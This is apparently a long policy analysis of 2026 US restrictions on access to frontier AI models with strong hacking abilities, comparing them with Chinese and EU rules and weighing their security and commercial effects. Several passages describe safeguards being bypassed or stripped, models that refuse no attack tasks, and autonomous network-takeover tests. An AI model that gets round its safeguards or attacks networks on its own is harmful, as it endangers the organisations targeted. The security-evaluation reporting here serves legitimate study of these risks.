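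June 2026 resembled the crisis more than normal times, because officials were deciding quickly, about individual companies, with no published criteria. But access to a restricted model is much less important to most firms than a bank rescue, so 12% is probably too high for any company that isn't built around one of these models.

### Vendors under Europe's privacy law

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and left the market open to every company. Websites often use outside vendors for advertising, measuring visits and other tasks, and the GDPR made websites more responsible for what those vendors did with personal data.

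The researchers recorded which vendors more than 27,000 websites used before and after the law. One week after it took effect, websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU and were more likely to drop small ones. Market concentration among vendors rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained the most. Most of these changes had faded by the end of 2018, but they persisted in advertising, the area that regulators watched most closely.

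No official had to approve vendors or keep a list of acceptable ones. Websites apparently worried about legal risk and chose the companies that seemed safest, which were usually the largest. Business customers may choose AI vendors the same way if they are unsure which models the government will tolerate. The study is therefore good evidence of how buyers respond to uncertainty, but not of the profit from exclusive access, because any website could still use a small vendor.

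Without a binding limit on entry, an advantage that came from customers' caution mostly wore off in about seven months.

### A plausible range

The outside cases differ from the 2026 previews, and from each other, in the features that should matter most.

| Case | Length of advantage | Who had it | Substitutes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug vouchers | About 4 months | 31 vouchers awarded in 11 years | Often a competing drug | $67 million to $350 million per sale |
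| Suharto's Indonesia | As long as he stayed in power | Companies close to the president | Few | About 23% of the value of the best-connected companies |
| EU privacy law | About 7 months, longer in advertising | No limit on numbers | Many | Vendor concentration up 17% at first |
| Mythos Preview | About 2 months until Fable 5's launch | About 50 organizations, then about 200 | OpenAI reportedly caught up within weeks | Not measured |
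| GPT-5.6 preview | 13 days | About 20 companies | Older models from several developers | Not measured |

Missing a preview like GPT-5.6's probably cost most companies almost nothing. Scaling voucher prices down to 13 days would give a value of $7 million to $37 million, but only for a company that stood to gain as much as the maker of a best-selling drug. Businesses' weak interest in Fable 5 suggests that few did. Security vendors and consultants might be exceptions, because they can sell what the model finds.

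Several months of early access would be worth far more if few companies were approved and other models were clearly worse. The best-placed companies could then gain tens of millions of dollars a month, as voucher buyers expect to. Mythos Preview might have been worth that much to a few security companies if rival developers had taken longer to match it. The gain would shrink as the number of approved organizations grew from 50 to 200, just as voucher prices fell when more vouchers became available.

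Repeated approval at officials' discretion could affect the value of a whole company. The American studies found effects from zero to about 12%. Indonesia's 23% is best treated as an extreme, because one man controlled access to almost everything there. The effect should be near the bottom of the range for large companies with many products. Double-digit effects are plausible for a smaller firm whose main product depends on a restricted model, particularly if officials keep changing who may use it.

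## How do China and the European Union control access?

China decides which AI services companies may offer to the public. The European Union lets developers release a model without permission but can restrict it afterwards. Neither approves a model's customers one by one, as US officials did in June 2026, and neither gives a chosen group of customers a head start over their competitors. Both systems can still favor some companies, because China's rules create demand for models from Chinese developers and the EU's rules are easiest for developers that can afford the paperwork.

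### What companies must file in China

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to file many generative AI services with the government before offering them to the public. The rule covers services with "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities," according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. These are services that could influence what people think or get them to act together, and almost any public chatbot might qualify. The rule doesn't apply to models that companies use only internally, so a Chinese bank could give its analysts an unfiled model.

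A company that offers its own model applies through its local internet regulator and completes the filing with the national one, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A company whose app sends requests to a model someone else has already filed only has to register the app locally. For example, Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, has filed its Qwen models, so a startup that builds a travel assistant on Qwen could use the local procedure. Either way, the product must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" requirement, under which companies must also file the underlying algorithm.

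China's cybersecurity standards committee published pass marks for the security assessment in a 2024 document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*. A company had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of its training data by hand and find at least 96% acceptable. It then had to ask the model at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. The question bank covered 31 risks, including violations of "core socialist values," discrimination and invasions of privacy.

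The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse, but no more than 5% of a set of permitted questions, some of which were about China's political system and history. A developer therefore couldn't pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

China's tests mostly cover what a model says, while the American reviews of 2026 covered hacking. A model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview could in principle pass the Chinese tests, and a harmless model could fail them if it gave too many unwelcome answers about politics.

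Beijing's regulator has cut its average filing time to two months, partly by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That average presumably excludes pending applications and the time companies spend preparing, so a newcomer should probably plan for longer.

China officially calls its system "filing," but Loesel (2026) argues in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that it has become a licensing regime. He writes that regulators began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its politics. Loesel is an American think-tank analyst who fears that US reviews would drift the same way, so he has a reason to stress the worst features of the Chinese system. His description still seems right, because a company that must file can't lawfully launch until the regulator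 accepts the filing.

### Has filing concentrated the Chinese market?

Chinese regulators had accepted 64 generative AI services onto their register by December 2023 and 302 a year later (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025). The total was 748 at the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026).

By October 31, 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered another 955 apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Companies added 133 of those services and 224 of those apps in September and October.

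These are counts of services rather than companies, and some companies have several. A few popular services could also have most of the users, which the register would not show.

Many services depend on another developer's model. Of the 201 models filed in Beijing by early 2026, developers had built 92 independently and fine-tuned the other 109 from models already on the register, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial*. The 955 registered apps also all run on filed models. Small companies have a reason to build on filed models because local registration spares them a national filing, and this probably brings customers to the models' owners. The market is still far from closed, since Beijing alone has 92 independently built models.

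The register also leaves out part of the market. According to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026), regulators acted against more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules in the first phase of a 2026 enforcement campaign. That is over six times the number of services and apps on the register in October. Many products may therefore reach the public without going through either procedure, although the campaign also covered other violations.

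On this evidence, filing has not kept the number of Chinese suppliers small. It has been a much bigger obstacle for foreign ones.

### Apple's search for a Chinese partner

Apple introduced its AI features, called Apple Intelligence, in iOS 18.1 in late 2024 but could not offer them in China. Regulators had warned that foreign companies faced a "difficult and long process" unless they worked with a local partner, according to the news site Apple World Today. Apple considered ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and the search company Baidu before choosing Alibaba, according to VOI's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's Qwen3 Model*. By February 2025, Apple and Alibaba had reportedly submitted their features for approval.

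Apple's Shanghai company completed its filing about 17 months later, on July 8, 2026, according to *Apple Intelligence ofrecerá servicios de IA para móviles en China* (2026). That wait was more than eight times Beijing's average, although Apple and Alibaba may have changed the features in the meantime.

Apple still couldn't launch, because the industry ministry also had to clear phones containing the new models. On September 29 the ministry renewed the license for Apple's folding phone, the iPhone Duo. The updated license lists one model from Apple and two from Alibaba, Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026).

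Developers in China could try Apple's AI features in a test version from November 4. ifeng's *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026) reports that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, can pass some requests to Qwen, which can also answer questions about photos and documents and write original text. Apple's newest version of Siri and its image-making app, Image Playground, are missing, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026).

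Apple released a third test version on December 1 and planned the general release for later that month, according to Sina's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026). So most iPhone owners in China were still waiting for the features in early December, more than two years after they first appeared elsewhere.

A foreign company can file its own model, but it still seems to need a Chinese partner. BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model* describes an early plan in which Apple's models would run on the phone and Alibaba would add a layer to censor their output. By August 2026 Apple was training its own model for China with Alibaba's support, according to The Standard's *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibabas support*, which cites Reuters.

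Samsung, a South Korean company, completed its filing in the same batch as Apple. Merits & Tree's bulletin reports that several of Samsung's top phones will carry MiniCPM, a model from the Chinese developer ModelBest.

### What the partnership was worth to Alibaba

Alibaba's shares rose 7.8% on news of its partnership with Apple, according to MacDailyNews' *China’s Alibaba surges on news of Apple Intelligence partnership* (2025). They rose about 4% when Apple completed its filing in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Alibaba stock jumps 4% after Qwen is approved to run Apple Intelligence*. The July rise is better evidence of the value of approval, since investors had known about the partnership for 17 months, though it probably understates that value because some investors would already have expected approval.

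Alibaba gained because Apple, a foreign company with a huge number of customers, needed a Chinese partner and picked Alibaba. A filed model was not enough by itself, since Baidu and ByteDance had filed models too and Apple could choose among them. Having these alternatives probably limited how much Alibaba could charge Apple, even though the rules pushed Apple toward Chinese developers as a group.

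Chinese phone makers may also have gained, because the iPhones they competed with lacked these features. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive at the time, said Apple Intelligence had helped iPhone 16 sales where it was available, though he had an interest in saying so. Experts quoted in China Daily's *Apple AI to intensify competition* (2026) expect the December launch to increase competition in the Chinese smartphone market.

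### The EU's powers after release

The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks. But most developers must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for following copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Many open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements.

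The Act adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk." It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can add other models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. It must also test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Smaller developers whose models stay under the threshold usually avoid these duties.

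The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers. It can demand documents, and it can get access to a model to evaluate it if the documents are not enough or if it suspects a systemic risk. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

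Under the Act's timetable, the duties began on August 2, 2025, and the powers to evaluate, restrict and fine began a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring software, but it did not propose changing the August 2026 date for general-purpose models. On that timetable, the main enforcement powers had been in force for four months by December 2026.

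OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September shows how the EU and American systems differ. American officials could examine a model with "critical" hacking ability before its launch, although they had no legal power to demand this. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that the US government had requested no changes, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). The European Commission has the legal power to evaluate a model, but Constantin notes that this power begins only once the model is on the market.

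### Comparing the three systems

| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None for the customer lists, and a classified threshold for covered models | Published tests, but broad political standards | Duties and a computing threshold in the law |
| Time before release | Up to 30 days of voluntary government access, then a preview with no time limit | Two months on average in Beijing, about 17 for Apple | No required wait |
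| Appeal | None under the executive order, narrow for export controls | General administrative law | EU courts |
| Number admitted | About 20 customers for GPT-5.6 and more than 100 for Mythos 5 | 1,245 services and 955 apps | No limit |
| Foreign companies | The Mythos 5 list covered only American institutions | Apple and Samsung have filed services, with Chinese models on their phones | Same duties, plus a representative in the EU |

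The American and Chinese counts aren't directly comparable, because the American lists named customers who could use a model, while the Chinese register names services that anyone can then use. The 302 services on the Chinese register at the end of 2024 had more than 600 million registered users in total. When Alibaba files a new model, no Chinese software company gets exclusive early access, because its competitors can start using the model on the same day.

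Published criteria are most useful to a company with no contacts in government. A Chinese startup can run the tests on its own model before it applies, and a developer selling in Europe can work out whether its model crosses the computing threshold. A developer in the United States can't check its own model against a classified test, although a secret test is harder to game. The EU's threshold is a crude measure of danger, because a model trained with less computing power may still be very good at hacking.

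But clear criteria don't guarantee a quick decision. Apple could have read China's pass marks, but it had no way to predict a 17-month wait. China's 2023 rules also don't include their own appeal procedure. A company can challenge a decision under general administrative law, but it may have little to challenge while its application is pending, and it might not want to sue a regulator it will need again. In the EU, the Commission must hear a developer's side before fining it, and the EU's top court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

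European customers still depend on decisions made outside the EU. The AI Act did not help European members of Project Glasswing that lost access to Mythos 5 in June, because the Commission can take a model off the EU market but can't make an American developer supply one.

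## Does gating improve security, and can it hold?

Restricting a model can make computers safer if defenders get it first and fix serious flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Early access in 2026 helped defenders find flaws far faster than they could fix them. Their head start lasted only about five months before Chinese developers matched the restricted models' hacking abilities and published the weights.

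### Why defenders benefit from going first

An attacker can use a flaw almost as soon as they find it, but a defender has to confirm the flaw, write and test a patch, and get users to install it. If both sides get a powerful model on the same day, the attacker has the advantage. A restricted release gives the defender time to finish these steps.

Giving only a few companies access can still protect many people, because a company that patches a popular browser protects everyone who installs the update. A few months of restricted access may also have a lasting benefit, since attackers can't exploit a flaw that has been removed from the code, whatever model they use. Restricting access is also easier to reverse than publishing a model's weights, because officials can add companies if the list proves too cautious, but nobody can recall the weights once they are public.

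*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, treats the months between the release of a closed model and that of an equally capable open one as "preparation time" for defenders. That time helps only if defenders finish their repairs before the open model is released.

### What early access found and fixed

By May 22, about six weeks after Project Glasswing began, its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, including 400 serious ones. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

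Progress was slower in open-source software. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those rated serious and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

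Anthropic expected many more patches because most of its reports were still within the 90 days that the industry usually allows for a fix. But the backlog was still large when Garrity (2026) checked the company's public ledger nearly five months after the launch, for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. Anthropic had counted 26,153 findings, and only about a tenth had reached a maintainer. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Maintainers had therefore fixed about 8% or 17% of the flaws they knew about, depending on which number is right.

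Claude also seems to overstate how serious flaws are. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic would not release the details behind its numbers (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

The ledger leaves out partners' repairs to their own products, so it understates what the program achieved. Mozilla fixed more flaws in one Firefox release than the ledger lists as fixed across 113 open-source projects. Companies like Mozilla have engineers to do this work, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers.

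Some of the repairs didn't need a restricted model. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. This suggests that the main shortage was of people who could check and fix flaws, and approving more companies would not solve that.

The biggest gap in the evidence is how quickly people installed the patches. A patch protects only those who install it, and there don't seem to be any public figures on how long that took. Anthropic acknowledges that people often take a long time to install patches. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published comparable results for its Daybreak program. The early-access programs clearly helped partners find and fix flaws, but nobody has shown how many attacks they prevented.

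### The security leaders' letter

On June 14, two days after the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, security leaders published an open letter titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections." They addressed it to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to SC Media. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, organized it. The signatories included security leaders from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos (Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026)), and their number had grown to nearly 150 by June 16.

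The signatories argued that other leading models had the same problem Amazon's researchers reported in Fable 5, so Fable 5 was not uniquely good at such tasks. They also said the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. Stamos was also worried about future models, and said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research."

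Neither Lutnick nor Cairncross seems to have publicly replied to the letter. Commerce lifted the controls 16 days after the letter, but Anthropic had improved its safeguards and made commitments to the government by then, so it is hard to tell whether the letter influenced the decision.

The signatories' two main claims are somewhat at odds, because if other models were just as good, defenders could have used those for 18 days without much harm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the best attempt to settle how good the models were. It separates finding a flaw from building an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw.

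Mythos Preview was clearly better at building exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Epoch also found that GPT-5.5, which had reportedly caught up within weeks, was close only to an early version of Mythos Preview. The version that Glasswing partners received was much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits.

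The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Reports of serious flaws at 21 major organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partners free credits, so they may have found more simply because they searched more. Mythos Preview reported five problems in curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, but only one was a security flaw, and its severity was low. AISLE, a security startup, says even small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

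Mythos Preview did save defenders time. It can test a suspected flaw by building an exploit for it, so it raises fewer false alarms for people to check. That may be the best answer to the tension in the letter, because losing such a model would slow defenders down even if other models could find the same flaws.

The signatories had a strong case against the June order. Anthropic had shown that weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, and the order took Mythos 5 away from defenders as well as everyone else. Even the American institutions that got it back first went without it for 14 days. But the letter is a weaker argument against restricting a model's ability to build exploits, where Mythos Preview stood out.

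### What the UK network tests measured

AISI tests whether a model can take over a simulated company network without human help. In April, it reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish a test called The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, but AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The institute then built Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

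The models achieved these results under favorable conditions. The testers switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. An ordinary customer could not expect the same success against a real company. Even so, the results led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to tell organizations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

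The tests strengthen the case for controlling the most capable models, but they also make the US government's decisions look inconsistent. In June, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, although its best version later failed every attempt at Zero Energy. In November, individual subscribers got the much more capable GPT-6.2 Astra on launch day. One explanation is that OpenAI and the government now trust the safeguards more. If so, security depends more on whether the safeguards work than on who is approved for access.

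### How far behind are Chinese models?

Safeguards on American models offer little protection against a model that anyone can download and modify. How long the head start lasts therefore depends on how soon an open-weight model can do the same things.

In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The leading open model it tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai), matched a four-month-old Claude model on short tasks and an older one on simulated networks. An attempt on The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the Claude models.

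Moonshot's Kimi K3 was released that same month. British and American government testers evaluated it together and found it better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten runs, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

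The difference was larger on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for browser software. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). It never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so in about half of the 41 tasks. The security company Irregular also found that closed models kept a clear advantage on the hardest tests, mainly because they were more reliable over long operations (Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*).

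That lead over Kimi K3 did not last long. In September, an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. On December 8, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reported that the two models performed about equally well on AISI's newer simulated networks.

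| Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Type of test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Zhipu's newest model (September 2026) | Building exploits | 5 months |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Simulated networks | 5 months |

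These comparisons are rough. On one small network, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, which is too small a difference to show that either is better (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Neither model could break into Zero Energy, so OpenAI's newest models are still ahead of both. But each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost only about $42, and the model refused none of the tasks. Martin also cites a National Cyber Security Centre forecast that open-weight models will probably match today's closed frontier models in 2027.

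The head start ended before many smaller defenders could use it. Anthropic opened Mythos to applications from small security firms on October 6. By then, according to the House report, an open-weight model could build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Those firms could apply for the stronger Mythos 5, but Moonshot published the weights of a comparable model the next month.

Attackers may not need to wait for the best open models. The House report describes breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public accounts it cites, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. In AISI's July tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed worse on a simulated network than an American model from seven months earlier. The report doesn't establish which DeepSeek model the attacker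 used, but the case suggests a weaker model can be enough against some real targets. Restricting the newest American model would not have prevented such an attack.

Restrictions could still slow Chinese developers by making American models harder to copy. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distillation. The House committees say major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers. Selling only to a short list of vetted customers would make this harder. But Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 and has been on general sale for most of the time since June, so restricting Mythos alone may not have helped much.

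### American companies that use Chinese models

Chinese models can also replace American ones for ordinary business work. The House committees investigated three American companies that use them: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees concluded that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones.

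Airbnb uses Chinese models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarize roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). It runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

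Neither company pays a Chinese developer, because both can download the models for free. Data on business spending, such as Ramp's figures on payments to AI companies, can therefore leave out much of the competition from China. Running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

The committees' chairmen fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of network equipment. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 warning from Congress, and the government later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months. But that estimate covers a single case, and many companies use software that lets them switch models easily.

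The chairmen also warned that people can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. This is a serious danger, but stopping Airbnb from using Qwen to summarize support calls would not reduce it, because attackers can download Zhipu's model from anywhere. The committees' proposal to develop competitive American open-weight models could reduce companies' dependence on China, but it might also give attackers another powerful model to download.

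### How the chip rule could widen the gap

The government can also try to lengthen the head start by slowing Chinese developers. They can't freely buy the best American chips, but they have been able to rent them from data centers in other countries. The remote access rule that took effect on November 19 targets these rentals when they provide "significant" computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule was meant to stop companies from using these data centers to get around existing controls (BIS (2026)).

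Under the same rule, sellers need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials see a risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Morrison Foerster notes an exception for qualifying customers with headquarters in the United States.

Training a large model takes a huge number of chips, and developers need more for the experiments that come before it. A Chinese developer that loses rented chips might have to train a smaller model, run fewer experiments or wait longer between releases, any of which could widen the gap. The developer would also have less computing power for serving customers, which could make its hosted models slower or more expensive.

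The rule can't affect models that people have already downloaded. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in the same month that the rule took effect, so the institute's December results are no evidence of how well the rule works. Developers could also turn to Chinese chips, train more efficiently or rely more on distillation. The rule's effect will depend partly on how strictly officials interpret "significant."

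Still, unlike customer lists, chip controls can give defenders more time without stopping any American company from using an American model. Their costs fall mainly on chipmakers, data centers and foreign buyers.

### Misuse and lost customers

Officials who favor restrictions worry mostly about misuse. The House chairmen wrote that the U.S. government can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. When the gap is smaller, each month matters more to defenders, which is a reason to restrict new models quickly.

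Some critics, including presidential adviser David Sacks, worry more about losing customers to China. A company that can't get an American model may build its products on a Chinese one and stay with it after the restriction ends. These critics think restrictions make less sense when the gap between American and Chinese models is smaller, because customers have a good alternative and attackers will soon have one too.

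The evidence partly supports this concern. Some developers on OpenRouter moved to GLM during the June shutdown, though its low price also attracted them. Foreign customers have the most reason to look elsewhere, since the June order banned all of them at once. But the companies in the House report cited cost and flexibility as their reasons for using Chinese models, and the investigation began in April, before the government had restricted any of these models. For American companies, price is probably a much bigger reason than gating to use Chinese models.

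Anthropic's split between Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted customers could address both concerns. Most businesses don't need a model that can build exploits, so they lose little by using Fable instead of Mythos. But the split depends on Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's researchers found a way around some of them within days of Fable's launch.

### Why the length of the gap matters

The gap between closed and open models determines how much time defenders have and limits how long an approved company can keep its lead. Suppose defenders need four months to find a flaw, patch it and get the patch installed. Suppose also that the company from the earlier example, which must spend $5 million to apply and expects to gain $1.6 million from each month of advantage, keeps that advantage until an equivalent open-weight model appears.

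| Gap | Time left after repairs | Expected value of applying |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None, and repairs finish a month late | −$0.2 million |
| 5 months | 1 month | $3 million |
| 10 months | 6 months | $11 million |

A longer gap makes a restriction more useful for security, but it also makes approval more profitable. In this example, a chip rule that widened the gap from five to ten months would give defenders five more months and nearly quadruple the value of applying for approval.

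Slow approval wastes that time. If the gap is five months, a defender who waits three months for access has two months left for a four-month job. Even the 18-day shutdown in June used up about an eighth of a five-month lead.

But the commercial advantage of approved companies can end while defenders still need protection. Competitors only need to be able to buy a good enough model, which can be a closed American one with safeguards, whereas the security benefit lasts until attackers can get the same hacking abilities without those safeguards. Two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, a comparable model that kept its hacking abilities behind a filter. Businesses could therefore use it for ordinary work about three months before an open-weight model reportedly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. If someone breaks that filter, attackers gain those abilities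 months before they could download them.

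## Does case-by-case approval invite favoritism, and what would limit it?

Officials who approve companies one at a time, using criteria that outsiders can't read, could favor their friends and punish their critics without leaving much evidence. There is no public proof that they did so with a frontier model in 2026. But in an earlier federal program that granted valuable tariff exemptions company by company, donors to the president's party did better than donors to the opposition. Congress is now considering three bills that would put some of the government's power over AI models into law, and they would limit favoritism in different ways.

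### The charge and the defense

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, gives two hypothetical examples of favoritism. Before an election, an administration could give the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, early access to a new model as a "trusted partner". Or a president could hold back one developer's model while a competitor, perhaps one his family had invested in, released its own. Conner also finds it easy to imagine officials secretly demanding changes to what a model says in return for approving its release.

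Conner accepts that the June restrictions on Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. He bases his argument partly on this administration's record of going after its critics, but he doesn't think any president should have this power alone.

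Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, made a more basic complaint on the day the GPT-5.6 preview opened. He wrote in his post for the Foundation for American Innovation that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed," and by "nobody" he meant even the administration. Ball later joined OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the rules, so his more recent views need more caution than this one.

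If Ball was right, favoritism could arise without bad intent. An official with no standard to apply still has to decide, and will probably trust the companies whose executives they already know.

The administration doesn't seem to have published a defense of deciding case by case, and unnamed officials have mostly denied that they approve anything. One reasonable defense is that the threat changes quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Britain's hardest simulated network, and about four months after its general release OpenAI was selling a model that succeeded every time. A threshold set by regulation in June could have been out of date by November.

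If the criteria were published, a developer could also train its model to do well on a known test without making it safer, and a hacker could learn which weaknesses the government had looked for. And the restrictions lasted only 18 days for Anthropic's models and 13 for GPT-5.6.

These arguments justify secret tests better than they justify secret rules. Officials could announce who decides, how long a review takes and what a rejected company can do next without revealing anything about the tests. The restriction's short duration has limited the harm so far. But Anthropic got its models back only after making commitments to the government, so even a brief restriction gave officials a lot of leverage.

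### Did politics decide any of the 2026 cases?

The June 12 order against Anthropic is the most suspicious of the model restrictions. The administration had been fighting the company since February, the Commerce Department gave no reasons in its letter, and Anthropic showed that weaker models could find the same software flaws.

But the controls on Anthropic also have a plausible non-political explanation. The warning came from Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models and had no clear reason to hurt them. Officials reportedly asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 before ordering it to. Two weeks later the government restricted OpenAI's model too, although OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration. Commerce lifted its restrictions once Anthropic had a new safeguard, even though the Pentagon dispute was still unresolved. If the administration had mainly wanted to punish Anthropic,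 it could have kept the controls in place.

The strongest finding of political punishment is Judge Rita Lin's August ruling, in a dispute over government purchasing, that the government had retaliated against Anthropic. Her ruling makes it reasonable to suspect that the Commerce Department's June order was also retaliatory, even though the appeals court in Washington later upheld a separate designation. But the ruling doesn't show that the department acted for that reason.

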